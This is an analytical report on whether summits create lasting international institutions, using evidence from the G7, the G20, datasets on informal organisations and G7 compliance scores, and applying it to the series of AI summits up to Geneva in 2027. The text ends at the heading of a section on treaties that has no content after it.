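# Do technology summits build lasting institutions? The record from arms control, the internet and climate, and what it suggests for AI

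## What is a summit for, and what counts as a lasting institution?

A summit is a meeting where heads of state or government, or ministers acting for them, try to reach a political agreement or announce one their officials have already worked out. Regular summits date from 1975. The dollar had lost its link to gold and the first oil crisis had followed, so President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed that the leaders of six industrial democracies discuss the world economy at the château of Rambouillet, according to *The G7*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The group became the Group of Seven, or G7, when Canada joined the next year. Leaders of the G20, a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil, have held summits since the financial crisis of 2008.

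Governments have used the same format for artificial intelligence since 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, France the third in Paris in 2025 and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The series has no treaty and no permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) called it an improvised sequence and urged governments to give it a firmer structure. In October 2026 Swiss members of parliament from every group in the lower house told their government to aim for verifiable results in Geneva instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.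 People have made the same complaint about summits on other subjects, and some of those series have run long enough to test it.

### From the invitation to the communiqué

The former finance ministers who thought up the G7 wanted almost no preparation and "as few pettifogging bureaucrats as possible", a phrase quoted in *G7 Governance*. This informal approach lasted about two years, and by 1977 the Carter administration had pushed the group towards a fixed agenda and an official closing text. Preparing a summit now takes a year.

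Boehm (2019), who ran the preparations for Canada's 2018 summit at Charlevoix, Quebec, described in *The value of the G7* how the host prepares a summit. The host's leader first picks the themes, decides how many ministerial meetings will lead up to the summit and chooses which of the last host's projects to keep. The guest list follows from the themes. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau wanted to discuss plastic in the oceans, so Canada invited the leaders of the Marshall Islands, Jamaica, Haiti and Seychelles, along with Kenya and several others.

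A summit's texts are drafted by sherpas, the officials who represent leaders in the negotiations beforehand. Working groups of civil servants work under them, and there were about 34 such groups during France's G7 presidency in 2019. The main product is the communiqué, a joint statement that leaders issue at the end of the summit and that is not legally binding. Peter Harder, a former Canadian sherpa, told a Canadian Global Affairs Institute podcast in June 2025 that the sherpas often finished this text only the night before the leaders met. Finishing so late was partly a tactic to put pressure on colleagues who were holding out.

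So leaders write very little of what they sign, and mostly settle what their officials could not. At Charlevoix the sherpas negotiated for two nights without agreeing on how to mention the "rules-based international order", so the leaders chose the words themselves. The leaders could not agree on climate change, and the United States got a separate paragraph. In case the whole communiqué failed, Canada had prepared a chair's summary, which a host issues on its own authority when there is no consensus. It had also negotiated seven shorter agreements in advance that could be adopted without the communiqué. After the documents came out, President Donald Trump attacked the host on Twitter and tried to back out of the consensus, which no law prevented him from doing.

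What happens after a summit depends on ministers and the next host. Three months after Canada's summit, its environment and energy ministers met their counterparts in Halifax and raised new money for clearing plastic from the sea. France, the next host, kept a gender equality council that Canada had started, though it could have dropped it. Boehm could only guess what the United States would keep when it hosted in 2020.

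The AI summits follow the same routine with a smaller organization behind them. In June 2025, Switzerland offered to host the 2027 summit and began working with India, the host before it, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*. Switzerland has set aside six million francs and would rather have ministers responsible for AI attend than heads of government, because it expects their talks to be more "concrete", according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). The goal is a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later, when the United Arab Emirates takes over as host, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026).

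### Why involve leaders, and what it costs

The Swiss preference for ministers raises the question of what presidents and prime ministers add if officials do the drafting and ministers know the subject.

Leaders bring to a summit mainly their authority over their own governments. Two ministries can block each other for years, and only someone above both can end the argument. In *Has the G8 Summit Met Its Objectives?*, Bayne (2005) reviewed thirty years of summits and found that officials had prepared nearly every substantive agreement, but that several, including those on debt relief and Kosovo, needed leaders to step in before negotiators would conclude them.

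Leaders can also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, which a minister with a single portfolio cannot. Bayne's clearest case comes from the 2002 summit at Kananaskis, Canada, when the group included Russia and was called the G8. The United States backed a $1 billion top-up of World Bank funds for debt relief, and in return the others agreed to put up $10 billion over ten years to clean up nuclear and chemical materials in Russia. Leaders at the 1978 Bonn summit struck a bigger bargain across economic, trade and energy policy, which President Jimmy Carter and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt used at home to win acceptance for measures that voters disliked.

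A summit also gives leaders a deadline. In *Why summits still matter* (2014), Gareth Evans, a former foreign minister of Australia, argued that summits force agreement on matters that would otherwise drift, and that leaders can commit money on the spot. He is right about agreement, but action doesn't always follow. The G7 countries promised at three summits to finish the Uruguay Round, a long negotiation on world trade, and missed each deadline before succeeding on the fourth attempt in 1993. Bayne concluded that summits rarely solve a problem the first time and that most of their successes came from returning to a subject year after year. The summits took up the debts of poor countries six times between 1988 and 1999. If that is how summits work, a series that stops after a few meetings loses most of its value, even if its first communiqué was good.

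Evans and the two sherpas also think trust between leaders matters a great deal. Harder said of the G7, "It's a network, it's not an event", because leaders who have met will telephone each other during the year. This is plausible, but all three men made their careers in this kind of diplomacy, and the record only partly supports them. In the mid-1980s Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher, Helmut Kohl and François Mitterrand met repeatedly at summits and knew one another well, but Bayne counts those years as the least productive in the group's history.

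Experts at a conference before NATO's 2012 summit disagreed about whether heads of state should discuss technical questions, according to the Stanley Center's *Chicago Presummit 2012 Policy Memo* (2012). Some thought it silly to ask leaders to discuss questions they do not understand. Others thought the leaders' job was to prod the people who do understand them, a view that fits Bayne's evidence better.

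The drawbacks of a summit are political, because leaders bring all their quarrels with them. According to the Lowy Institute, a trade dispute between the United States and China prevented agreement on a joint communiqué at the 2018 summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Port Moresby, and the host issued its own text. In March 2014, seven leaders who had come to The Hague for a summit on nuclear security met separately and suspended Russia from the G8 over Crimea. They had good reasons, but the decision did nothing for nuclear security, and Russia holds one of the world's two largest nuclear stockpiles.

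The host's control over the guest list also causes trouble. The G20 has no charter that a member could appeal to, so in practice the host decides each year which countries take part. The United States, host of the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank or any other international organisation, on the ground that only sovereign nations belong. It also left out South Africa, a full member and the previous host. The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026) reports both exclusions. Britain, the next host, plans to invite the Fund and the Bank back in 2027, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). In October the American hosts had already dropped the customary group photograph of foreign ministers because Europeans objected to posing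 with Russia's Sergei Lavrov, as Sunny K S (2026) explained in *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?*.

### Kinds of institution

A *formal organisation*, such as the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund, is a body of states that rests on a treaty and has a secretariat, meaning permanent staff who serve it between meetings. An *informal organisation* is a recurring series of high-level meetings of three or more states that has neither a treaty nor a secretariat. The G7 and G20 are the standard examples. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, use a slightly looser definition of informal organisation, which includes bodies that have one of the two but not both.

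They also exclude conference series, on the reasoning that people attend a conference as guests and not as members of anything. By that rule it is doubtful whether the AI summits are an informal organisation yet, since the host decides whom to invite and there is no roll of members. A conference series can become one as it acquires structure, Vabulas and Snidal add. (Duncan Snidal is also among the authors of the memo that recommends more structure for the AI series.)

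Governments often choose to work without a secretariat. Informal arrangements let them act quickly, protect their sovereignty, keep information private and avoid supporting a bureaucracy. Some governments also use them to bypass a formal body whose rules don't suit them. Abbott and Biersteker show in *Informality in Global Governance* that states have increasingly turned to such arrangements since the 1990s. A summit without a headquarters is therefore not necessarily a failed attempt to build an organization like the United Nations.

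An *officials' network* is regular working contact, below the level of ministers, between regulators or technical agencies of several countries. Abbott and Biersteker give the example of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank supervisors meet, and note that some of these networks have grown nearly as elaborate as treaty organisations.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner defined a *regime* in 1983 as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the expectations of states and others converge in a given area of international relations. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons includes a treaty, an agency with inspectors, an informal group of exporting countries, and the expectation that a government caught secretly building a bomb will face consequences. Because a regime need not be an organisation, a summit could strengthen one without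 creating the other.

The last distinction is between hard and soft commitments. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), describe hard law as commitments that are legally binding, are precise, and give a third party, such as a court, the power to interpret and apply them. Soft law is weaker on one or more of these features. A communiqué is not legally binding and rarely gives a third party that power, but it can be quite precise, as with "$10 billion over ten years", which anyone can check. Vabulas and Snidal add that informal organisations, though vague, may create a fairly strong sense of obligation among their members. Whether a text is legally binding is therefore a poor guide to whether governments will feel bound by it.

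### Four tests

"Lasting" can mean several things, and people who argue about summits often have different ones in mind. Four questions separate them.

1. Continuation: does the body still meet after its founder leaves office?
2. Capacity: does it have its own staff and money?
3. Obligation: do members report against agreed rules?
4. Effect: did anyone act differently because of it?

Continuation is the easiest test to check, but it shows the least. It matters whether a summit outlasts its founder because a leader who invents a summit has a personal stake in the second one, and a successor has none. Even then, a body can go on meeting long after it has stopped mattering. This makes it hard to say when the Concert of Europe, the practice by which the great powers met to manage crises after Napoleon's defeat, came to an end. One historian dates its end to 1823 and another to 1848. Vabulas and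 Snidal date it to the crisis of July 1914, because they did not want to define an organisation by how well it worked, and because the Concert's members had used it for a conference on the Balkans as late as 1912–13.

Institutions vary in capacity. Vabulas and Snidal found nine full-time workers at one treaty organisation for Atlantic fisheries and 27 at another for tuna, compared with thousands across the United Nations. Even nine people can keep records and follow up on late reports. By contrast, a host's summit team usually returns to its ministries after the meeting, and Switzerland's six million francs will pay for an event.

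To pass the obligation test, an institution needs a rule clear enough that others can see when a member breaks it, and a regular occasion on which members have to show whether they have complied. The rule does not have to be in a treaty. The G7 passes the first test easily, but it would struggle with obligation and fails the capacity test outright.

Effect matters most and is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what governments would have done anyway. Boehm credits the G7 with a long list of results, including the Financial Action Task Force of 1989, which works against money laundering. A result that followed a summit was not necessarily caused by it. But the list does show that a summit can leave behind a body more durable than itself, so the tests have to cover those bodies as well as the meetings.

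An institution can pass the first three tests and still fail the fourth. Suppose twelve governments hold a summit on ferry safety and set up a Ferry Forum. It still meets every year, long after the prime minister who proposed it has retired. It has an office, fifteen staff and a budget from members' dues. Its one rule is that every ferry must carry a life jacket for each passenger, and each member files a yearly report, on time, showing that its ferries do. But all twelve countries already had that law before the summit, and their inspectors enforced it, so the Forum has not led any operator to buy a life jacket or made any passenger safer.

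## How often do informal meetings become permanent organisations?

About one informal organisation in four has eventually acquired a secretariat, a treaty or both, and most of the others have kept meeting without either. These figures come from Vabulas and Snidal's *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020), which lists every informal organisation they could find from 1815 onwards and records what had become of each by 2017. The list is the fullest evidence on two of the four tests, continuation and capacity, but the rates should be interpreted with care.

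Vabulas and Snidal started with the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a directory of non-profit international bodies, and kept those that fitted the definition of an informal organisation. Attendees had to be senior enough to make political commitments for their governments, and members had to have stated a common purpose, for example in a declaration or communiqué. Vabulas and Snidal then searched lists of alliances and global summits, followed references from one body to the next and consulted experts. They ended up with 149 organisations and a second list of well over 200 near misses, with a reason for rejecting each.

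The two researchers had to use judgement for many entries. They counted a group that changed its name or size as a single organisation, so the G22, G33 and G20 share an entry. If the records gave no clear end date and ten years had passed without any activity, they treated the last meeting as the organisation's end. Such choices can greatly change an organisation's recorded lifespan. In 2013 the same researchers dated the end of the Concert of Europe to 1914, but in the new list they chose 1856, which shortens its life from 99 years to 41.

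| State of the organisation by 2017 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing, with neither treaty nor secretariat | 94 | 63% |
| Had added a secretariat | 21 | 14% |
| Had adopted a treaty | 4 | 3% |
| Had added both | 11 | 7% |
| Had died without a replacement | 19 | 13% |
| Total | 149 | 100% |

Only eleven groups became formal organisations in the full sense, with both a treaty and a secretariat, and they took over 20 years on average. Vabulas and Snidal count ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) among the eleven. Including the OSCE is generous, since it has staff and a headquarters but no founding treaty.

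Two slow cases may also have pulled up the average of about 22 years. The Inter-American System took 122 years to become the Organization of American States, and the Imperial Conference, which brought together Britain and its dominions, took 34 to become the Commonwealth. If both are among the eleven, the other nine took an average of roughly ten years.

Thirty-two groups, or 21 per cent, gained a secretariat with or without a treaty, and this is the more useful figure for the capacity test. Only 15 adopted a treaty, so governments were considerably more willing to hire staff than to bind themselves in law. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that became informal.

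### Do informal organisations last longer?

The 13 per cent death rate for informal organisations looks low compared with the rate for formal ones. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) cites the Correlates of War, the standard dataset on formal organisations, in which 178 of 528 had died, or 34 per cent. In the paper's own enlarged dataset, the figure is 218 of 561, or 39 per cent. Vabulas and Snidal find the contrast surprising because an informal organisation has no staff with jobs to defend and its members can leave by not turning up.

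Part of the gap comes from counting different events. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 218 deaths, but in 61 of them a successor took over, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, and another 40 were mergers or absorptions. Vabulas and Snidal count a group as dead only if nothing replaced it. Without those 101 cases, the death rate for formal organisations falls to 21 per cent. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) also leave out replacements and mergers. They count 136 deaths among 532 formal organisations, about a quarter.

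Age explains much of the remaining difference in survival between informal and formal organisations. Manulak and Snidal report in *The Supply of Informal International Governance* that the number of informal organisations has risen from 27 to over 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. The 94 unchanged informal organisations were 19 years old on average in 2017. Formal organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average, so many informal ones have not yet reached the age at which formal ones tended to fail. Most informal organisations also have not been through a period like the 1930s and 1940s, when a quarter or more of all formal organisations died in each decade.

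The ten-year rule also undercounts deaths among young groups. A group that last met in 2010 could not count as dead in 2017 unless somebody had recorded its end. When Vabulas and Snidal tried a five-year rule instead, the death rate rose to 18 per cent.

Dividing deaths by years of existence allows for differences in age. In the data that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used, formal organisations died at a rate of about seven per thousand years of existence. Vabulas and Snidal's figures allow a rough estimate for informal ones. The 94 continuing groups have existed for a combined total of about 1,800 years. If the other 55 each spent ten to twenty years as informal organisations, the total for all of them is roughly 2,300 to 2,900 years, and 19 deaths give a rate of seven or eight per thousand years. On this estimate, informal organisations die about as often as formal ones.

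That still doesn't prove that a secretariat makes no difference, because formal and informal organisations do different work. Security is the main work of 32 per cent of informal organisations but only 4 per cent of formal ones, and among formal organisations, those working on security are the most likely to close without a successor. An informal group might therefore be more likely to survive than a formal one with the same job, but the low figure of 13 per cent is not evidence of this.

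An organisation can also survive in name while doing almost nothing. The political scientist Julia Gray, who has studied economic organisations, calls these "zombies" and distinguishes them from working organisations and dead ones. Zombies sometimes revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed in 2012. Gray found that capable staff with some independence from governments did most to keep an organisation active.

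Informal groups have no permanent staff, so their activity rises and falls with their members' interest. Germany, France and Poland founded the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with political reconciliation, and ten years later they were using it to support Poland's entry into the European Union. Relations cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and in 2018 Chancellor Angela Merkel tried to revive the group. A list that classifies groups only as active or defunct does not show these changes.

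### How the definition changes the count

Charles Roger and Sam Rowan instead call an organisation informal if states founded it with a non-binding agreement, whether or not it has a secretariat. Their definition includes groups such as Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, which has a permanent office in Singapore. *Analyzing International Organizations* (Roger and Rowan, 2020) has membership data for 217 informal organisations. Their 2021 paper of the same title covers 260, compared with Vabulas and Snidal's 149. According to *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (Roger and Rowan, 2022), informal organisations make up a third of all those in operation.

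The choice of definition affects how often informal organisations appear to become formal. Roger and Rowan still class a group as informal if it hires a secretariat without adopting a treaty. By their definition, 10 per cent of the 149 organisations in the table became formal, compared with 24 per cent if either a secretariat or a treaty counts. The definition also affects comparisons of size. Vabulas and Snidal found that informal organisations are smaller than formal ones, with an average of 24 members against 37, but Roger and Rowan found the two kinds similar in size.

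Roger and Rowan found that the standard data on formal organisations wrongly include as many as 30 bodies that never had a founding treaty, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the Nordic Council. They also repeated three earlier studies that had drawn conclusions about all international organisations from formal ones alone, and some of the results changed once informal organisations were added. This matters for what follows because most research on why organisations grow or die covers only formal ones.

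### Why some organisations grow

An organisation's founding agreement seems to affect how far the organisation later grows. *Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) followed 41 regional organisations between 1950 and 2019 and sorted their founding agreements into two kinds. A closed agreement sets a defined task. For example, members of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) wanted only a free trade area. An open-ended agreement states a broad ambition without saying where cooperation should stop. The agreement behind the South American bloc Mercosur, for instance, looks forward to an "ever closer union" of peoples.

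Organisations with open-ended agreements added an average of 8.1 policy areas over their lifetimes, out of a possible 25, while those with closed agreements added 3.1. Delegation, meaning the handing of authority to staff, courts or assemblies that governments do not directly control, also increased more under open-ended agreements. On a scale from 0, where governments keep all the authority, to 1, where independent bodies hold it, delegation rose by 0.21, compared with 0.07 under closed agreements.

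Lenz and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a vague purpose lets members take up new subjects without renegotiating the treaty. As the subjects pile up, governments need someone to set the agenda, collect information that all sides trust and judge whether members are complying, so they delegate those jobs. Mercosur's members set up a secretariat, a permanent tribunal and a parliament within about sixteen years, while NAFTA's institutions barely changed in thirty.

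Governments that already want a strong organisation may write open-ended treaties, in which case the wording reflects their ambition rather than causing the growth. Lenz and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only the differences in treaty wording that could be predicted from older ties between the founders, such as a shared colonial past. The effect on policy areas remained. But countries with a shared past may find it easier to cooperate whatever their treaty says, and the check for this relies on just three organisations that changed their agreements.

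Public hostility can stop member states from delegating more authority to an organisation when it takes on new subjects. In organisations made up mostly of democracies, this happened once the press was reporting about 30 protests a year against the organisation.

All this evidence comes from organisations that already had a substantial permanent staff, usually 30 people or more, so they had passed the capacity test before their growth was measured. *Informal organizations over time* (2024), an article in *Cooperation and Conflict*, is about why members of informal organisations delegate more authority over time, even though a main attraction of the informal design is that it limits how much they can delegate.

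The 32 informal groups that hired a secretariat show that governments do sometimes change their minds. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that states need a formal organisation when they want someone to run operations or want firmer commitments from one another, but that an informal group is enough if they only want to talk and coordinate. By that reasoning, a summit series is unlikely to acquire staff until its members agree what the staff should do.

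### What kills an organisation

Formal organisations have tended to die in bursts, around wars and political upheavals. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied the 47 that existed on the eve of the First World War and found that 16 died during the war or in the decade after it. These included both security organisations and six of the ten economic ones, but only two of the 19 technical ones. The International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union, which did practical work of little political consequence, were among the survivors. On average, the survivors had twice as many members as the organisations that died.

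The pattern over the whole two centuries is similar. Organisations tended to last longer if they were global rather than regional, large rather than small, or did technical or scientific work. The link with size is hard to interpret because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. Young organisations were also at greater risk, and about half of those that ended did so within twenty years of their founding.

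Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied formal organisations between 1909 and 2014 and found that, overall, member withdrawals made no clear difference to the risk of an organisation ceasing to exist, even when several members left together. The government that leaves is usually the one that disagrees with the rest, so the remaining members may find it easier to work together. In 40 per cent of cases, the departing government later rejoined.

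The exit of a founding member is more serious. Their estimate implies that it multiplies the risk that an organisation will cease to exist in the following year by about five, although the plausible range is from about 1.4 to 20. Some of these exits were probably symptoms of decline. For example, founding members left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, but both events followed from the end of the Cold War.

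The most surprising result is that organisations were less likely to die when an economically powerful member left. The United States announced its withdrawal from twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011, and none died. It rejoined six, including UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, which had reformed in the meantime. The UN's industrial development agency lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996, but it cut its staff and kept the support of other members.

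The statistical evidence for this result is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect is so extreme that almost certainly no organisation in the sample died in the year after a powerful member left. But the sample included only 100 such withdrawals, and at the usual death rate of 0.7 per cent a year, we would expect fewer than one death among them anyway. It is safer to conclude that organisations usually survive the loss of a powerful member than that the loss helps them. Some do not survive, such as the International Bauxite Association, which dissolved after Australia, the world's largest bauxite producer, announced its departure in 1991.

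These findings apply only loosely to summits. An informal organisation collects no dues, so it loses no income when a government stays away. But it depends on someone agreeing to host the next meeting, so a host that pulls out could do more damage than an ordinary member that leaves.

### The odds for the AI summits

The AI summits would probably qualify under Vabulas and Snidal's newer rules, though their 2013 definition left this in doubt. States now count as members if they attend, membership can change between meetings, and a rotating host is normal. The 149 bodies they list include the Global Forum on Migration and Development, which developed and developing countries take turns to chair. The rules still exclude one-off meetings and conference series with a specific and temporary purpose.

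If the AI summit series behaves like an average informal organisation, it has about a 13 per cent chance of gaining a secretariat or a treaty in the next ten years, based on the rough count of years used above. Over the same period, it has about a 4 per cent chance of gaining both and about a 7 per cent chance of ending. By far the most likely outcome is that it continues as it is.

The estimate of how many informal groups die is probably too low. Vabulas and Snidal warn that their list favours groups that are easier to trace, which tend to be established, large, visible online or from rich countries. The list could easily miss a series that lapsed after three or four meetings, which is about as many as the AI series has held. It leaves out one-off summits altogether. The leaders at Rambouillet in 1975 planned a single meeting, and if they had kept to that plan, the data would not include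 the G7, even as a group that died.

AI is also hard to match with past cases because governments treat it as both a technical and a security matter. Technical organisations have lasted best and security organisations worst, and an average across all 149 groups combines the two types.

A summit can also create something lasting without itself changing, and none of these counts would record it. Vabulas and Snidal exclude officials' networks because the people in them cannot make political commitments for their governments. A summit that led safety regulators to work together for decades would therefore be counted only as a summit. Nor does the G7 get credit for the permanent staff of the Financial Action Task Force, which it founded. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni leaves out organisations founded by other organisations, which by some counts are now the majority.

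## Do governments keep the promises they make at summits?

A summit can meet for decades while its members ignore what they sign, so its survival doesn't show whether governments keep their promises. The longest-running scorecard comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of students and scholars based at the University of Toronto, which has graded G7 governments on their promises since 1996. The long-run average score is 78 per cent, which is less impressive than it sounds because a government that only partly kept every promise would score 50 per cent.

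### How the scoring works

Analysts begin by counting the commitments in a summit's texts. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to be a specific promise of future action that binds the members themselves, so "we will" and "we pledge" usually count, while "we welcome" and "we urge" do not. A summit can produce hundreds of commitments. The program picks a sample, typically about twenty for recent G7 summits, and searches public sources for what each member did before the next summit.

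A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group then converts the average into a percentage:

percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

The long-run 78 per cent is therefore an average score of about +0.56. Very different records could produce that average. Governments could fully keep 56 of every hundred promises and partly keep the other 44, or fully keep 78 and break 22.

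The latest full results are in the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and found average compliance of +0.61, or 80 per cent. The summits of 2021 to 2024 all scored 90 per cent or more. Each of the eight members, including the European Union, received a mark for each commitment assessed. Of these 160 marks, 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for failure, so members fully complied in about two-thirds of cases. *AI for Global Governance*, by Rapson and Kirton, gives lower long-run figures of 62 per cent for the G7 and 54 per cent for the G20.

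The six digital commitments in the Kananaskis sample scored an average of 91 per cent, against 76 per cent for the other fourteen. The table lists them alongside the lowest-scoring commitment.

| Commitment | Full | Partial | Failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote investment in quantum technology | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Work with poorer countries to close digital divides | 7 | 1 | 0 | 94% |
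| Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 6 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 6 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Promote security measures that can withstand quantum computers | 6 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Support training for jobs in the quantum sector | 6 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets based on common standards | 0 | 5 | 3 | 31% |

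Most of the digital commitments require little of governments. A government can "sustain" investment by continuing what it already does, and nobody can say how much "promoting" is enough. The minerals roadmap, by contrast, was supposed to contain minimum criteria for a market, so anyone could check whether it did.

The same problem affects the group's earlier scores on AI. In *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), the group's director, John Kirton, reported average compliance of 92 per cent on AI and concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But G7 leaders made 57 AI commitments between 2018 and 2024, and the average covers only four of them. One, to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100 per cent. The others were about retraining workers, rallying partners around the G7's "open and human centric" approach to AI and setting up talks on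 generative AI. None of the four required a government to test or restrict an AI system.

A wider sample gives a lower figure. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 332 G7 commitments on digital technology of all kinds. It puts average compliance at 74 per cent for the 22 that have been assessed, slightly below the G7's average for all subjects.

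### Does the wording matter?

The group has identified more than twenty features of a commitment that might raise compliance, such as a numerical target, a deadline or the name of an organisation that will help carry it out. Some simple comparisons support this. Compliance with climate commitments averages 74 per cent, but the average is 79 per cent for those that name the United Nations climate convention and 76 per cent for those with a deadline, according to Pirzada, a senior researcher in the group. The group's analysis in *G7 France: The Évian Summit* shows that compliance with energy commitments averages 85 per cent, and 88 per cent for those with deadlines. Energy compliance was 100 per cent in years when energy ministers met or leaders created a formal energy body.

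These are mostly differences of a few points, and commitments that name an organisation may differ in other ways from those that don't. Rapson and Kirton tried to separate the influences statistically, using nearly 14,000 assessments of individual members. For the G7, they estimated that compliance was 30 per cent more likely if ministers had met before the summit, and 22 per cent more likely if the G7 had set up a body of officials on the subject. Firmer language and ministers' meetings were also associated with higher compliance in the G20.

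But G20 members were 40 per cent less likely to comply with a commitment that mentioned a date, and 55 per cent less likely if it mentioned money. This seems to contradict the advice to set targets. One likely reason is that a date or a sum of money makes failure easy to see, while an analyst can find some evidence of compliance with almost any vague promise. If so, leaders could raise their scores by being less precise, even though precise promises might change more. All the features that Rapson and Kirton tested, including economic conditions, explained only 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in compliance.

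### Do easy promises inflate the score?

Kirton has tried to answer the objection that governments score well by promising little. A test added to the coding manual in March 2026 sorts the 20 Kananaskis commitments by their verbs. Promises to "adopt", "implement" or "promote" something counted as ambitious, while promises to "continue", "sustain" or "develop a roadmap" did not. The manual gives average compliance, based on the group's interim scores, of 78 per cent for the twelve ambitious commitments and 35 per cent for the other eight. These figures would mean that governments are much better at keeping hard promises than easy ones.

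The 35 per cent understates compliance because Kirton had halved the scores of the unambitious commitments as a penalty. Before halving, they averaged about 70 per cent. The remaining gap between the two groups depends on one commitment, the minerals roadmap, which had scored 25 per cent by then. Without it, the other seven average about 78 per cent, the same as the ambitious group.

The 1996 Lyon summit supports Kirton better. Compliance there averaged 78 per cent for twelve ambitious commitments and 60 per cent for nine unambitious ones. But a commitment's verb is a poor guide to its difficulty, since under this rule promoting investment in quantum technology counts as more ambitious than getting eight members to agree on criteria for a minerals market.

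The choice of sample may also raise the score. The group looks first for important commitments that cover the summit's main subjects, but its rules also let it favour those that a government can carry out within a year and that leave reliable public information. This probably excludes some of the hardest commitments. The group replies that nobody could assess every commitment, and it invites corrections to its published scores. Another of its rules lowers scores by giving a member −1 if analysts search everywhere and find no evidence.

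The G20 figures have the same limitation. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) reports average compliance of 71 per cent for 2008 to 2024, based on 447 assessments, though the summits made 3,656 commitments.

### A harsher measure

The economists von Furstenberg and Daniels had already graded the first fifteen G7 summits (1975–1989) in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (1992), with much less flattering results. They used only the 209 promises they found specific enough to check against figures, and divided the change a country achieved by the change it had promised. A government that promised to raise economic growth from 3 per cent to 5 per cent would score 1 if growth reached 5 per cent, 0.5 if it reached 4, 0 if it stayed at 3, and −0.5 if it fell to 2.

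The average was 0.317, which is best read as governments delivering roughly a third of the change they had promised. The Toronto formula would convert this to 66 per cent, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 78 per cent, despite being fairly close, because zero means different things on the two scales. Von Furstenberg and Daniels give a 0 to a government that changes nothing, whereas Toronto gives a 0 to one that has done part of what it promised.

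Energy promises did well, at 0.67. Promises to reduce inflation, which made up 40 per cent of the sample, averaged only 0.22. Governments don't fully control inflation, but the ten promises about measures they could take directly, mostly on taxes and spending, averaged 0.28, no better than the rest.

The two studies' findings differ partly because the economists looked at results, while the Toronto group looks mainly at government action, which can include a new law, a budget, a task force or even a speech. A government can take every step it promised without bringing the result any closer. Governments may also have improved since the 1980s. The Toronto group's scores on trade rose from an average of 52 per cent for 1975 to 2003 to 78 per cent for 2004 to 2024, according to *G7 France: The Évian Summit*. But von Furstenberg and Daniels gave the few early trade promises they could test their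 highest average for any subject, so the evidence for improvement is weak.

### What would governments have done anyway?

Even a perfect score would not show that a summit had changed anything. To find its effect, researchers would need to know what each government would have done that year without the promise, and they can't observe that. If growth was already heading from 3 per cent to 4.5 per cent when leaders promised 5, a country that reached 5 would get a perfect score, although the promise could have added at most half a point. Von Furstenberg and Daniels said they did not dare to judge whether their positive average came from real effort or from leaders forecasting correctly.

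The Toronto group's rules make the problem worse because they don't require proof that the summit caused a government's action, so a government can comply by chance. A government also gets full marks if it had met the commitment before the summit and doesn't reverse course.

The group defends this rule by arguing that keeping a policy is also a decision, and that policies can lapse if leaders stop reaffirming them. This is reasonable when a government was considering abandoning the policy, but the scores don't show which cases those are. The group also gives more weight to actions with a clear link to the summit. More generally, it argues that leaders would not spend time and risk their reputations on promises they did not intend to keep. Von Furstenberg and Daniels, by contrast, thought that leaders often make bold promises even when success is unlikely, because voters like to see them doing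 something.

Researchers can't observe what a government would have done without its promise, but they can get some idea by checking whether a trend changed afterward, or by comparing countries that made the promise with similar countries that didn't. Promises are also easier to assess when they name something people can count, like the nuclear material that some states offered to give up at the nuclear security summits. Pledges by AI companies raise the same difficulty, since a company may promise what it already does.

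### Do treaties work better?

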